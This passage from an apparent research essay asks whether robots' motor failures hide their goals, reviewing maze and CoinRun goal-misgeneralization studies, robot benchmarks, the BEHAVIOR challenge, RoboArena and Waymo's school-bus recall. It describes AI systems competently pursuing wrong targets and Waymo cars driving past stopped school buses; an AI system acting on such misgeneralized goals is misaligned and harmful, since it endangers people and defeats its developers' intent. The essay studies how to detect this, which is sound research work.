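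Trials in which an agent reaches neither object matter because the agents typically did not pursue most objects. Brown and Young treat these trials as a choice of nothing. Every open square in their mazes is accessible, so indifference is a reasonable explanation, but an agent might also get stuck because it has never faced a maze without its goal. These trials therefore leave the agent's goal unrevealed, even though the experiment removes motor skill from the test. Pairs that include the agent's training object may help, since an agent that finds it can evidently still navigate when a second object is present.

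The study is better evidence about how goals generalize than about whether they fail before skills do. An agent trained to reach a red cross has no correct choice between a blue cross and a red ring, so neither choice violates an intended goal. The results also come from one network design, with a single training run for each sequence of objects. Still, they make it less surprising that a robot would go for whatever is conspicuous or was rewarded earlier, since either tendency can arise without a developer choosing it.

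### Language models that leave the moving to others

The second way to take motor skill out of the test is to keep the robot but separate planning from control. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) describes a planner paired with a small controller built for the particular environment. The planner, an existing network that handles both images and text, writes an instruction based on the scene. The controller turns that instruction and the camera images into movements.

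A tester can read the planner's instruction before the robot moves. If the planner writes "pick up the kettle" and the cup ends up on the floor, there is little doubt that the planner selected the kettle. With a VLA, the tester would have to infer the selected object from the path of the arm.

Some planners take motor skill into account, though, and this makes their choices harder to interpret. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) describes SayCan, in which a language model scores possible next steps. The system multiplies each score by an estimate of how feasible the matching skill is at that moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model gives 0.6 to picking up the cup and 0.3 to picking up the kettle, while the feasibility estimates are 0.3 and 0.9:

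cup: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

kettle: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The robot goes for the kettle because the system predicts that it would fumble the cup, even though the language model gave the cup, the correct target, a higher score. The system calculates the language model's score and the predicted chance of success separately, so a tester who records both can see why the robot chose the wrong target.

### What planning scores measure

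Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Bench*, removed the robot altogether. They argue that earlier tests mix errors of decision with errors of execution. One of these is EmbodiedBench, in which a model's score reflects its reasoning and its actions together. Plan-Bench instead asks 699 questions about pictures of physical scenes, and another language model marks the answers. Of the 28 models tested, the best answered 75.0% correctly. The five commercial models scored as follows:

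| Model | Understanding space | Following events over time | Planning several steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.8% | 57.1% | 43.9% | 46.4% |

Accuracy varied widely by type of question. Qwen3.8-Max correctly answered 92% of questions about ordering steps under constraints and 90% of those about routes, but only 58% of those about rearranging objects and 38% of those about keeping count of objects across a series of pictures. Kimi-K3 correctly answered 93.3% of questions about capacity but 10% of those about rearranging objects.

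None of these errors implies a wrong goal. A planner that counts the same cup twice may produce a useless plan for the task it was asked to do. So even without the arm, failures in seeing and planning can hide a system's goal, much as a clumsy grasp does. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, a robot retrieving something from a drawer. The robot may need better evidence about the handle, a different order of actions or a grasp that is physically possible, and its goal can be right in each case.

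In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the control problem but varied how much help the model received. They tested coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, on simulated robots. In the "Privileged" setting, a model could read the simulation's exact state and restart any number of times before submitting a solution. In the "Standard" setting, it had only the robot's sensors and usually could not restart. The instruction, starting scene, time limit and rule for success were the same in both settings.

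On the 391 tasks in both settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with the extra help and 30% without it. The instructions were the same in both settings, so misunderstanding them can hardly explain the difference. Restarts helped the model more than knowing exactly where objects were, and in stages that needed precision, knowing exact positions did not help on its own.

A model can answer questions about plans well and still control a robot poorly. Qwen3.8-Max, the best model on Plan-Bench, solved 3.7% of Wang and colleagues' Standard tests and 9.5% of their Privileged ones. The gap between the two benchmarks does not measure motor skill, because they use different tasks and Wang and colleagues left out those they judged easy. Scores are also low on RoboDojo, another set of simulated robot tasks. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, without any training for those tasks, succeeded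 22.48% of the time, compared with 6.91% for π0.5.

Wang and colleagues also divided 427 tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge, putting a tomato inside and closing the fridge, and had other AI models label the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. Weaker models were much more likely to fail before making the contact that the task required. These attempts may not show what the model was trying to do. The stage label is not enough to tell, because a failure at "open the fridge" could come from a gripper that slipped or from a model that was trying to open the cupboard.

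### The objection that competence is built in

A critic can object that these experiments compare goals with skills but give the skills no chance to fail. In the maze, a step to the left works the same way wherever the cheese is. If the mouse heads for the empty corner, the researchers have shown that its goal failed under a change that could not have affected its ability to move.

This is only partly fair to the maze experiments. The mouse's moves always work, but it can still fail to find a route, as some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents did. The agents that sought the corner did show real skill in navigating mazes they had never seen. But moving the cheese didn't make navigation harder, and neither did moving the coin in CoinRun. The researchers chose a change that separates the goals, which works well for finding goal misgeneralization but poorly for estimating how often skills would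 fail instead.

The objection is more serious for planners with ready-made skills, because engineers supply the competence separately and the planner's choices are mainly evidence about a language model. If the model writes "pick up the cup" in a kitchen it has never seen, it has understood a request, which is unsurprising given how much text it was trained on. The controller may still respond by reaching for where cups used to be, as VLAs often did in familiar scenes. The written instruction shows only the planner's target, which can differ from the controller's.

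Defenders of these experiments can reply that a system's goal can be observed only where the system is reliably competent, as the definitions of goal misgeneralization imply. A mouse that can walk anywhere in its maze is also more like the highly capable systems in Soares's prediction than a clumsy robot is in one respect, because poor motor skill doesn't limit where it can go.

The reply succeeds if the question is whether a system that keeps its skill also keeps its goal. The maze experiments show clearly that their own agents often do not, unless enough of their training separates the intended goal from the proxy. But the reply does not make such experiments a valid test of whether skills generalize further than goals. Suppose a robot's skill survives in only 5% of new kitchens, and it pursues the wrong goal in 90% of those. It would then competently pursue the wrong goal in 4.5% of new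 kitchens and fail for lack of skill in 95%. An experiment that secures the skill in advance can measure the 90% but not the 5%.

Testers can also measure competence instead of assuming it, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. Some of their agents failed the checks. A planner test that takes the movements for granted cannot detect such failures. If testers measure competence on a physical arm, some trials will again reveal no target, but the number of those trials helps show how far the robot's skill generalizes.

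## Observations of robot arms, walking robots and self-driving cars in use

Researchers choose which failures an experiment can produce, so experiments provide little evidence about which kind is most common in ordinary use. Clumsiness hides a robot's goals mainly if motor skill is usually the first thing to fail. Records from workplaces, competitions and public roads provide a rough check on that assumption. It holds fairly well for robot arms but poorly for walking robots, and in the best documented failures of self-driving cars, the steering and braking worked.

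### Which tasks robots do reliably

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated how well robots could do 14 tasks in early 2026. Their report, for the research organization Epoch AI, covers reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new places and objects. For each task, they considered whichever robot did it best:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Established commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |
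| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks are already in some kind of real use, while most object-handling tasks are not. Rivière and Denain attribute this mainly to the precision each task requires. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass.

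Physical Intelligence reports that its robot succeeds 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. A Google DeepMind robot laced a shoe in 70% of trials in an easy version of the task and 40% in a messy one, although the messy version had more demonstrations. Each robot had the same job in the easier and harder cases, so the lower success rates probably come from difficulty seeing and handling the material.

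Specialized robots like these are poor evidence about goals, however, because a robot trained only to lace shoes has little else to pursue. Evidence from warehouses has a similar limitation. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking robots are over 99% reliable, and note that companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot. This makes the movements easier, but also leaves little doubt about which item to pick up. A delivery robot likewise gets its destination from a customer's order. The pattern in the table could therefore partly reflect how clearly people specify the target.

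Homes would be a better test, but few robots have been tested in them. Rivière and Denain find that most demonstrations feature robots fine-tuned for particular tasks in particular settings, and they advise readers not to assume that skills transfer where nobody has shown it. The main exceptions are tidying and laundry. π0.5 has tidied homes that were not in its training data, and a later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Rivière and Denain suspect that robots may handle a new home more easily than a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it.

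Rivière and Denain see broad pretraining as the most promising route to better transfer. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared a broadly pretrained model with models trained for single tasks. Rivière and Denain report that, across 1,800 physical and 47,000 simulated trials, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task. This is good evidence that broad training helps robots overall, but it does not distinguish improvements in aim from improvements in execution.

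### How the BEHAVIOR winners sorted their failures

Finding out what fails first requires examining failures one by one, which the winners of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge did for some of theirs. In this competition, a simulated two-armed robot attempts 50 household tasks that take 6.6 minutes on average. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry, an adaptation of π0.5. The entry fully completed 12.4% of trials in the private evaluation and scored 26% with partial credit.

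The team labelled failures on 15 of the 50 tasks with reasons from a list. Clumsiness in picking things up or letting them go was the most common, at about a third of failures. Doing steps in the wrong order came next, followed by odd behaviour that the team attributed to unfamiliar situations. The robot usually reached the right place, but in rare cases it headed for the location of a different task.

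A third is probably too low for motor failure as a whole, since the team used separate labels for falling over, getting stuck and being unable to reach an object. Another label covered failures of perception, where something was outside the head camera's view, such as the floor in front of the robot. The odd behaviour is hard to classify because small deviations from the demonstrated path often made the model freeze or move at random, and such a trial may not reveal a target. The Robot Learning Collective's web page *winning behavior 1k challenge* describes the labels as subjective and meant only to give a general picture.

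The competition also gave the robot few chances to pursue the wrong target. Larchenko and colleagues replaced the written instructions with a learned code for each of the 50 tasks, so the robot had no wording to misinterpret. The trials varied the positions of objects and the robot's starting pose but introduced no new tasks or kinds of object. Wrong targets might be much more common with unfamiliar requests, as they were for VLAs in LIBERO.

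Some errors in the order of steps look like wrong goals but happen because the robot has lost track of its progress. When the robot has just picked up a radio, its cameras show almost the same picture as when it is about to put the radio back. A network that sees only the current picture may therefore put the radio down too early, and an observer might conclude that the robot was trying to return it to the table. Larchenko and colleagues reduced such mistakes by adding a component that estimates and remembers the current stage of the task.

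Another of the team's changes gives better evidence than the labels do. After missing a grasp, the robot often closed its gripper on nothing and got stuck, because the demonstrations almost never showed a gripper reopening after a miss. The team added a rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations. With the rule, the score across 39 trials on 13 tasks was 2.2 times as high. Opening the gripper gives the robot no information about which object to go for, so in the trials that the rule rescued, the network must already have been able to direct the arm to the right object, and its failure to retry had hidden this.

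Models trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes, but the model trained on all 50 could also pick up things it had dropped. But it did worse on certain tasks. The team suggests that those tasks may have made up too little of the training, or that the model confused similar-looking tasks. If confusion was the cause, training on more tasks made the robot's skills less brittle but also gave it more tasks to mistake for the right one. Langosco and colleagues would expect something like this, since they argue that a system needs diverse training before it can stay skilled while pursuing the wrong goal.

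### What testers noticed at seven universities

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger record with physical arms. Testers at seven universities used the same type of arm but chose their own scenes and instructions. In each of 612 sessions, a tester compared two models without knowing which they were, then scored five others on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The testers rated each model's progress from 0 to 100 and explained in their own words which of the two hidden models they preferred.

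The written comments contain information about aim that the scores lack. In one session, both models picked up a cup they were supposed to push, then set it down on the table, which looks like the wrong action done skilfully. In another, a model halfway through closing a drawer turned to some plastic food, then returned to the drawer. One tester noted that a model had solved its task "by chance after multiple attempts", which a success rate would count like any other success.

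Atreya and colleagues did not count failures by cause, but they had o3, a language model from OpenAI, summarize the comments on each robot-control model. The summary for a version of π0-FAST lists both motor failures and wrong targets. The robot froze after a first error, held on to objects that it should have released and collided with shelves. It also picked up objects that resembled the requested one, and it moved when the instruction was to do nothing.

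The summary does not show which failures were most frequent. The researchers' prompt asked o3 to list common failures and gave freezing and grabbing the wrong item as examples, which may be partly why o3 listed them. The researchers checked the summary's claims about which kinds of task this model did better on than its rivals, and most of those claims matched the actual results. But a model can lose a comparison for many reasons, so this check does not confirm the summary's explanations of why this model failed.

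Penn PAL Lab, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, tried the same version of π0-FAST in its own kitchen setting. The lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* reports that the model needed no tuning for the new workspace. Its poster, *Pi0 Experiment in the Wild*, notes that the model could still carry out a task without a language goal. Jang and colleagues similarly found that simulated robots given an empty instruction often completed a familiar task.

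The assumption that motor skill fails first has moderate support for robot arms. Clumsiness was the largest category in the only set of failures sorted by hand, but most of those failures fell into other categories. The assumption has less support for walking robots.

### Walking on new ground and in new bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tested whether a single network could control robot bodies it had never trained on. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying their proportions, joints and how far the joints could bend. They set aside about a fifth of the robots for testing. They trained a separate network for each of the others by trial and error, then trained a single network to imitate all of those networks.

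The more bodies the researchers used in training, the better the final network did on the bodies they had set aside. The gains levelled off at around 100 bodies for four- and six-legged robots but continued for two-legged robots, which fall over more easily.

The researchers then ran the network, without further training, on two physical robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the two-legged Unitree H1. The Go2 walked over grass, gravel and cobblestones. When the researchers reduced the range of one of its knees by 20%, it settled into a stable limp.

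The robotics company Skild AI describes more extreme changes in *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025). The company says its engineers trained a controller on 100,000 simulated bodies, then tested it on robots left out of training. When they removed the lower legs of a four-legged robot, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before finding that large swings from the thigh would move it forward. When they jammed the wheels of another robot, it began to walk, and it went back to rolling once they freed the wheels. The company chose which examples to show and gives no success rates, so these results are best treated as proof only that such recoveries can happen.

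Together, the two sources are evidence against the claim that low-level skill is always the fragile part of a robot. A controller that copes with a stiff knee or a missing leg is still skilled far outside its training conditions, which supports the half of the generalization thesis about capabilities.

The other half concerns goals, and these controllers are given theirs from moment to moment. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, the network π chooses each action a from the robot's current state s, a description φ of its body and a commanded velocity v:

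a ~ π(s, φ, v)

The command v consists of three numbers that set how fast the robot should move forwards or backwards, move sideways and turn. The reward during training depends on the same command. A person or another program has to supply these numbers, and the network only has to make the legs produce the requested motion.

A network like this could still learn a very simple wrong goal. For instance, if every command in training had been to go forward, it might walk forward whatever the command. The physical robots walked both forwards and backwards, so they evidently did not have that fault. But whoever sends the commands determines whether they walk towards the kitchen or a flight of stairs. Longer walks over rougher ground would provide more evidence of skill without testing any goal beyond the next step.

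### Waymo's cars and the stopped school buses

A self-driving taxi also gets its destination from outside, but its software decides when to stop, wait or give way. It can therefore drive skilfully and still do the wrong thing. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* (2025). The cars operate only within set areas, so this is not evidence that they could drive anywhere, but they regularly meet traffic there that is arranged in ways no engineer planned.

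In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, as reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. If that is accurate, the sensors and brakes worked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

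Incidents with school buses are better documented. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta paused at a side street beside such a bus, then turned in front of it and drove along its side while students were getting off. Schools in Austin reported many similar violations, recorded by cameras on the buses.

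Waymo gave its explanation in December 2025, when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had designed features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

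Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October 2025, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all the affected cars. After the update, a car stopped for a school bus was no longer supposed to move to avoid blocking another vehicle. Waymo said the fault had caused no collisions.

### A learned goal, a perception error or a faulty rule

In Waymo's account, the cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus, so the software had detected a reason to wait. Its mistake was to predict that waiting would obstruct someone and to give that prediction priority over the stop signal. A simple perception error does not fit this account.

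It took both mistakes to cause harm. Putting clearing the way first did no harm in these encounters until the predictions changed, and the bad predictions would have caused none if the software had always put staying stopped first. "Faulty rule" is therefore the closest of the three descriptions, as long as it includes the faulty prediction that triggered the rule.

The case resembles goal misgeneralization, since the car drove competently but did something it should not have done. But Waymo's engineers had deliberately given the car the aim of not blocking buses, whereas nobody had told the agent in CoinRun to move right. The problem also came from a change in the software rather than the road. One part of the system began to produce different predictions, and another responded to them in a way its designers had not intended.

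The recall report does not specify which of these parts are trained networks. If a network had learned from driving data to give way to buses, the comparison with CoinRun would be closer. Giving way to a bus is part of treating it correctly in most traffic, so the data might rarely show that waiting for its passengers matters more. A stopped school bus would then separate giving way to the bus from waiting for its passengers, as moving the coin separated two goals in CoinRun. Waymo's description of designed features makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

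The recall report also does not explain many of the incidents. It links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, but Austin's schools alone had counted 20 incidents by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Blad notes that Atlanta's schools later reported nine violations since May 2025. Some of these may have come before the August release.

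One incident after the update happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

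Here the car stopped correctly, and its question suggests that the software was uncertain about the scene and would have kept waiting if the answer had been "Yes". The human assistant made the immediate mistake. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. But a camera on the side of the bus would have shown the car stopping and then driving on too soon, as in many of the earlier cases, and the video would not show whether the cause was a bad priority in the software or a wrong answer from a human.

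In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents happened after the company finished installing the update. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. The update may have failed to correct the fault, or it may have corrected that fault while other faults continued to cause the same behaviour. NHTSA plans to determine the causes of the later incidents.

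These cases support the idea that the remaining errors of self-driving cars concern what the car should do. Even when steering and braking are dependable, however, such errors can come from perception, prediction, priorities or human advice, and only some of these relate to goals.

### How failures enter the record

The way people record failures affects which kind appears common. If a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus, a camera may record it and the police may issue a citation. If the car waits beside the bus for a minute after the lights go off, probably nobody will report it to a regulator. Traffic citations therefore capture confident violations and mostly miss hesitation. Company videos of robot arms have a different bias, because most are short and heavily edited, and a company has little reason to show a robot moving clumsily or going for the wrong target.

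Open tests can also have missing trials. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to test models for RoboArena often did not complete all the evaluations they were assigned. If they tended to stop when a model was doing badly, or when their own model was not involved, the remaining trials would be a biased sample.

Even an accurate count of failures has to be compared with the number of opportunities to fail. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country, so the known violations are probably a small fraction of those encounters. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that human drivers commit the vast majority of such violations in Austin, but they also make far more of the trips, so this does not show that Waymo's cars are safer around buses. A fair comparison would need the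 number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

Human help makes the robots' own abilities harder to judge. Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. Loki Robotics, which has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, has said that many unusual cases required remote control.

In workplaces where people help the robots, a success rate measures the combined performance of robots and helpers. When a person takes over early, the record may also not show what the robot would have done next, so the outcome of that trial is unknown to researchers studying the robot's goals.

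Explanations of a failure usually come afterwards, often from people with a stake in them. The BEHAVIOR winners labelled their own robot's failures, and Waymo wrote the account in its recall report. Both groups know their systems far better than an outsider could, but their explanations are not independent measurements.

A stronger test of a proposed cause is to change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. The gripper rule came close to this, because it changed a single response and the scores rose, though there were only 39 trials. Waymo's update was a weaker test, because the same release also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses. Even if the violations had stopped the next day, the public record would not have shown which change stopped them.

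## What more skilled robots would reveal, and how to test for it

As robots become more dexterous, fewer of their failures should leave it unclear what they were reaching for. Greater dexterity will also make a robot that was already reaching for the wrong object complete the wrong task more often.

Suppose a robot asked for a cup tries to fetch it in 70 of 100 trials and tries to fetch a kettle in the other 30. If it succeeds in 20% of its attempts, it fetches the cup 14 times and the kettle 6 times. If an upgrade raises its success rate to 90%, it fetches the cup 63 times and the kettle 27 times. It now fetches the wrong object more than four times as often, though it chooses between them as it did before. Someone who counted only completed tasks might conclude that the upgrade had damaged the robot's goals.

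### From π0 to π0.5

LIBERO-CF, the set of new requests in familiar scenes, allows a comparison of this kind between two generations of Physical Intelligence's models. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports these averages:

| Measure | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Touched old task's object | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| Completed old task | 45.0% | 60.9% |
| Touched requested object | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| Completed requested task | 9.6% | 13.2% |

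π0 and π0.5 touched each object at about the same rate, but π0.5 completed more of both tasks. After touching the old task's object, π0 finished the task about 71% of the time, compared with 93% for π0.5. Completions of the old task rose by 16 percentage points, and that difference alone accounts for more than 13 of them. Both models completed between four and five old tasks for every requested one, as we would expect if π0.5 was better at carrying out tasks but chose between them the same way π0 did.

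The averages, however, conceal large changes in opposite directions:

| Request | Touched old task's object, π0 → π0.5 | Completed old task, π0 → π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Background object | 37.1% → 61.3% | 19.1% → 56.9% |
| Different object from the usual one | 59.4% → 68.8% | 45.0% → 66.8% |
| Longer job | 83.1% → 58.4% | 63.1% → 50.4% |
| Object absent from fine-tuning | 72.4% → 74.0% | 52.9% → 69.6% |

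Only the requests for objects absent from fine-tuning clearly fit the explanation. With background objects, π0.5 went for the old object far more often than π0 did, so its target selection seems to have worsened. Target selection improved on the longer jobs, where π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6% of trials, compared with 20.4% for π0.

Dexterity probably doesn't explain π0.5's advantage either. With ordinary LIBERO instructions, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of trials and π0.5 in 96.9%. When the researchers removed the instruction, π0's success fell to 18.5% and π0.5's to 51.7%. π0 evidently depended more on the words, so a request that conflicted with the scene may have disrupted its movements without redirecting them. π0.5 may have completed the old task more often simply because the new request disrupted it less.

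Comparing two separately trained models can't settle the matter either. π0.5 learned from a broader mixture of robot and other data, which could have changed its preferences, its movements and the influence of the instruction all at once. Stronger evidence would come from improving one robot's execution without retraining the network that selects its target. The BEHAVIOR winners made such a change when they added a rule for reopening an empty gripper. If a robot with this kind of fix completed more wrong tasks but went for the wrong object no more often than before, it must already have been choosing wrong targets before the fix.

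### Skill in new settings by late 2026

Robots have become more skilful since π0.5, including in places they have not seen. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model whose training adds more information to the usual short instruction, including notes on the speed and quality of each recording and pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The notes let the developers train on clumsy recordings without making the robot clumsy, since they can ask for top quality when they run it.

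π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 did in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It often succeeds in more than 90% of trials on tasks from its training, and in 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. It folded T-shirts on a heavy two-armed industrial robot in 80% of trials, although the developers had collected no laundry data with that robot. Ten experienced human operators, who were also new to the task on that robot, succeeded in 80.6% of trials. π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, while the people who recorded the demonstrations on a smaller robot had often tilted the gripper, so it was not just copying their movements.

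It is debatable how new the new tasks were. One was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included another robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the size of their data set makes it hard to judge how novel an instruction is. According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), π0.7 succeeded with the air fryer in 5% of attempts without guidance and 95% when a person guided it. The arms presumably had the necessary skill in both cases, so most of the unguided attempts failed because the robot couldn't work out what to do next.

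Google DeepMind has released two generations of its robotics model in the same year. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presented the July version as a model for controlling an entire body. Its skill was uneven in the company's own results, reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. A humanoid robot succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but in only 36% at screwing one in. A simpler pair of arms with two-fingered grippers succeeded at general picking and placing 74.2% of the time.

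In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the next version in November. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports the company's claim that success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. A success rate can double only if it starts at 50% or lower, so the largest gains must have come in tasks the July model failed at least half the time. In two Mercedes-Benz factories, robots running the new model sorted car parts into trays with 96% success after weeks of further training. That reliability is impressive, but it is little evidence of how a robot would perform in a kitchen it has never entered. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* quotes Parada describing a choice between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do a broad range of tasks.

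Comparisons by people outside these companies show weaker results. On RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, the highest-scoring trained robot policy that Qin and colleagues list, DM0.5, succeeded 19.34% of the time. That is nearly three times π0.5's score, but DM0.5 still failed about four trials in five, and those failures could hide which target it was pursuing.

Progress could also come suddenly. In a Substack post, ameliakmichael argues that general-purpose AI models might soon control robots through smaller models, or build simulations realistic enough to train them. Either approach could avoid the slow work of collecting demonstrations. Google DeepMind already uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate thousands of simulated trials from camera recordings. ameliakmichael concedes that robots may still need large amounts of real-world data, and that coding agents have not yet sped up robotics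 dramatically. If progress is sudden, researchers will have little time to design a test for wrong targets once robots are skilful enough to take it.

### What developers publish about wrong targets

The published results for these models cover successes in much more detail than what the robots did when they failed. π0.7's developers came close to measuring wrong targets with two requests that reversed patterns in the robot's training data. In that data, clearing a table meant putting trash in a trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, and the developers asked for the opposite. They also asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when they had only collected recordings of food going from a fridge to a microwave.

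π0.7 did considerably better than its predecessors on both. Putting a plate in one bin is about as hard as putting it in the other, so clumsiness should affect right and wrong choices about equally. This makes the reversed table-clearing task well suited to measuring a wrong-target rate. But the main results do not separate plates that ended up in their usual bin from plates the robot dropped. For the tests in new kitchens and bedrooms, Ai and colleagues report the share of instructions the robot followed correctly, which combines choosing and doing. The earlier π0.5 paper had scored object selection and placement separately.

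π0.7's developers have data that could help. People marked the mistakes in its training recordings, but they used the same label for failing to grasp an object and for performing the wrong step. Splitting that label in two would show how often each mistake occurred in those recordings.

The figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5 also don't separate motor failures from wrong targets. The factory robots had to place parts in the exact order each vehicle needed, so the remaining 4% could include both dropped parts and wrong parts placed skillfully. Google DeepMind also reports a 98.8% safety rate on 1,500 prompts that try to get a robot to do something dangerous. That rate measures resistance to harmful requests, and a robot could score well while fetching a kettle for someone who had asked for a cup. According to Infobae, Argon helps researchers work out from video why a task failed, so Google DeepMind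 may be able to count wrong targets without much extra work.

The available wrong-target rates for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 come from outside researchers. In their LIBERO tests, the model followed swapped requests in one set of scenes and ignored them in another.

### Making the target readable

Some newer designs form a representation of a movement's purpose before the arm moves, which gives testers something to read. Lee, Mo and Han (2026) argue in *Act with Intent* that imitation teaches a robot which movement to make without teaching it what the movement is for. During training, a separate vision-language model processes each stretch of a demonstration, including its video, and generates a statement of what that stretch is for. The part of the VLA that produces movements learns to recover that model's internal representation of the purpose from the current image, the instruction and the arm's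 position, and uses it to compute the movement. The robot doesn't need the separate model after training.

The method raised GR00T N1.7's success on four simulated tasks from 64.3% to 84.7%, and π0.5's from 52.3% to 58.8%. On physical robots, average success rose from 62.0% to 68.7%. GR00T N1.7 reached only 68.0% on the simulated tasks when it was trained to predict the future without an explicit purpose, so the purpose seems to help. Most of GR00T N1.7's gain came from one task, where success rose from 36% to 96%. We can't tell from these success rates whether a robot failed because it had the wrong aim or because it executed the right one badly.

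If testers could translate the recovered purpose back into words, they might be able to identify the target in trials where the arm fails early. They would have to check it against behaviour, because the robot can act without relying on it. Lee and colleagues make information about the scene and the instruction pass through the recovered purpose in half of the training steps, on average. When the robot is in use, that information can bypass the recovered purpose, so an old habit could still affect the robot's actions. The recovered purpose can also be wrong, because the network may infer it from the scene alone.

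π0.7's pictures offer another kind of readout. While the robot works, a second network generates images of the desired result, and a tester could look at whether a plate appears in the trash or in its usual bin. The pictures were critical to π0.7's success at moving food from the microwave to the fridge. This suggests that the robot had lacked a clear target more than it had lacked skill, but the pictures also show where the arm and gripper should be, so they could have improved the movement as well.

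### What each side should expect

Improving robots can test the mechanism behind Soares's prediction but not the prediction itself, which concerns far more capable systems. The rival views make different predictions about the wrong-target rate, meaning how often a robot goes for the wrong object when the request conflicts with its habit:

| View | As skill improves, the wrong-target rate should | Results that would count against the view |
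|---|---|---|
| Generalization thesis | Stay high, or fall more slowly than motor failures | The rate falls at least as fast as motor failures, even in conflicts that training did not cover |
| Millidge's view | Fall at least as fast as motor failures | The rate stays high in broadly trained robots that handle both objects well |
| Data diversity decides | Depend on how often training separated the request from the scene | Equally skilled robots have the same rate despite very different data, or the rate changes with skill alone |

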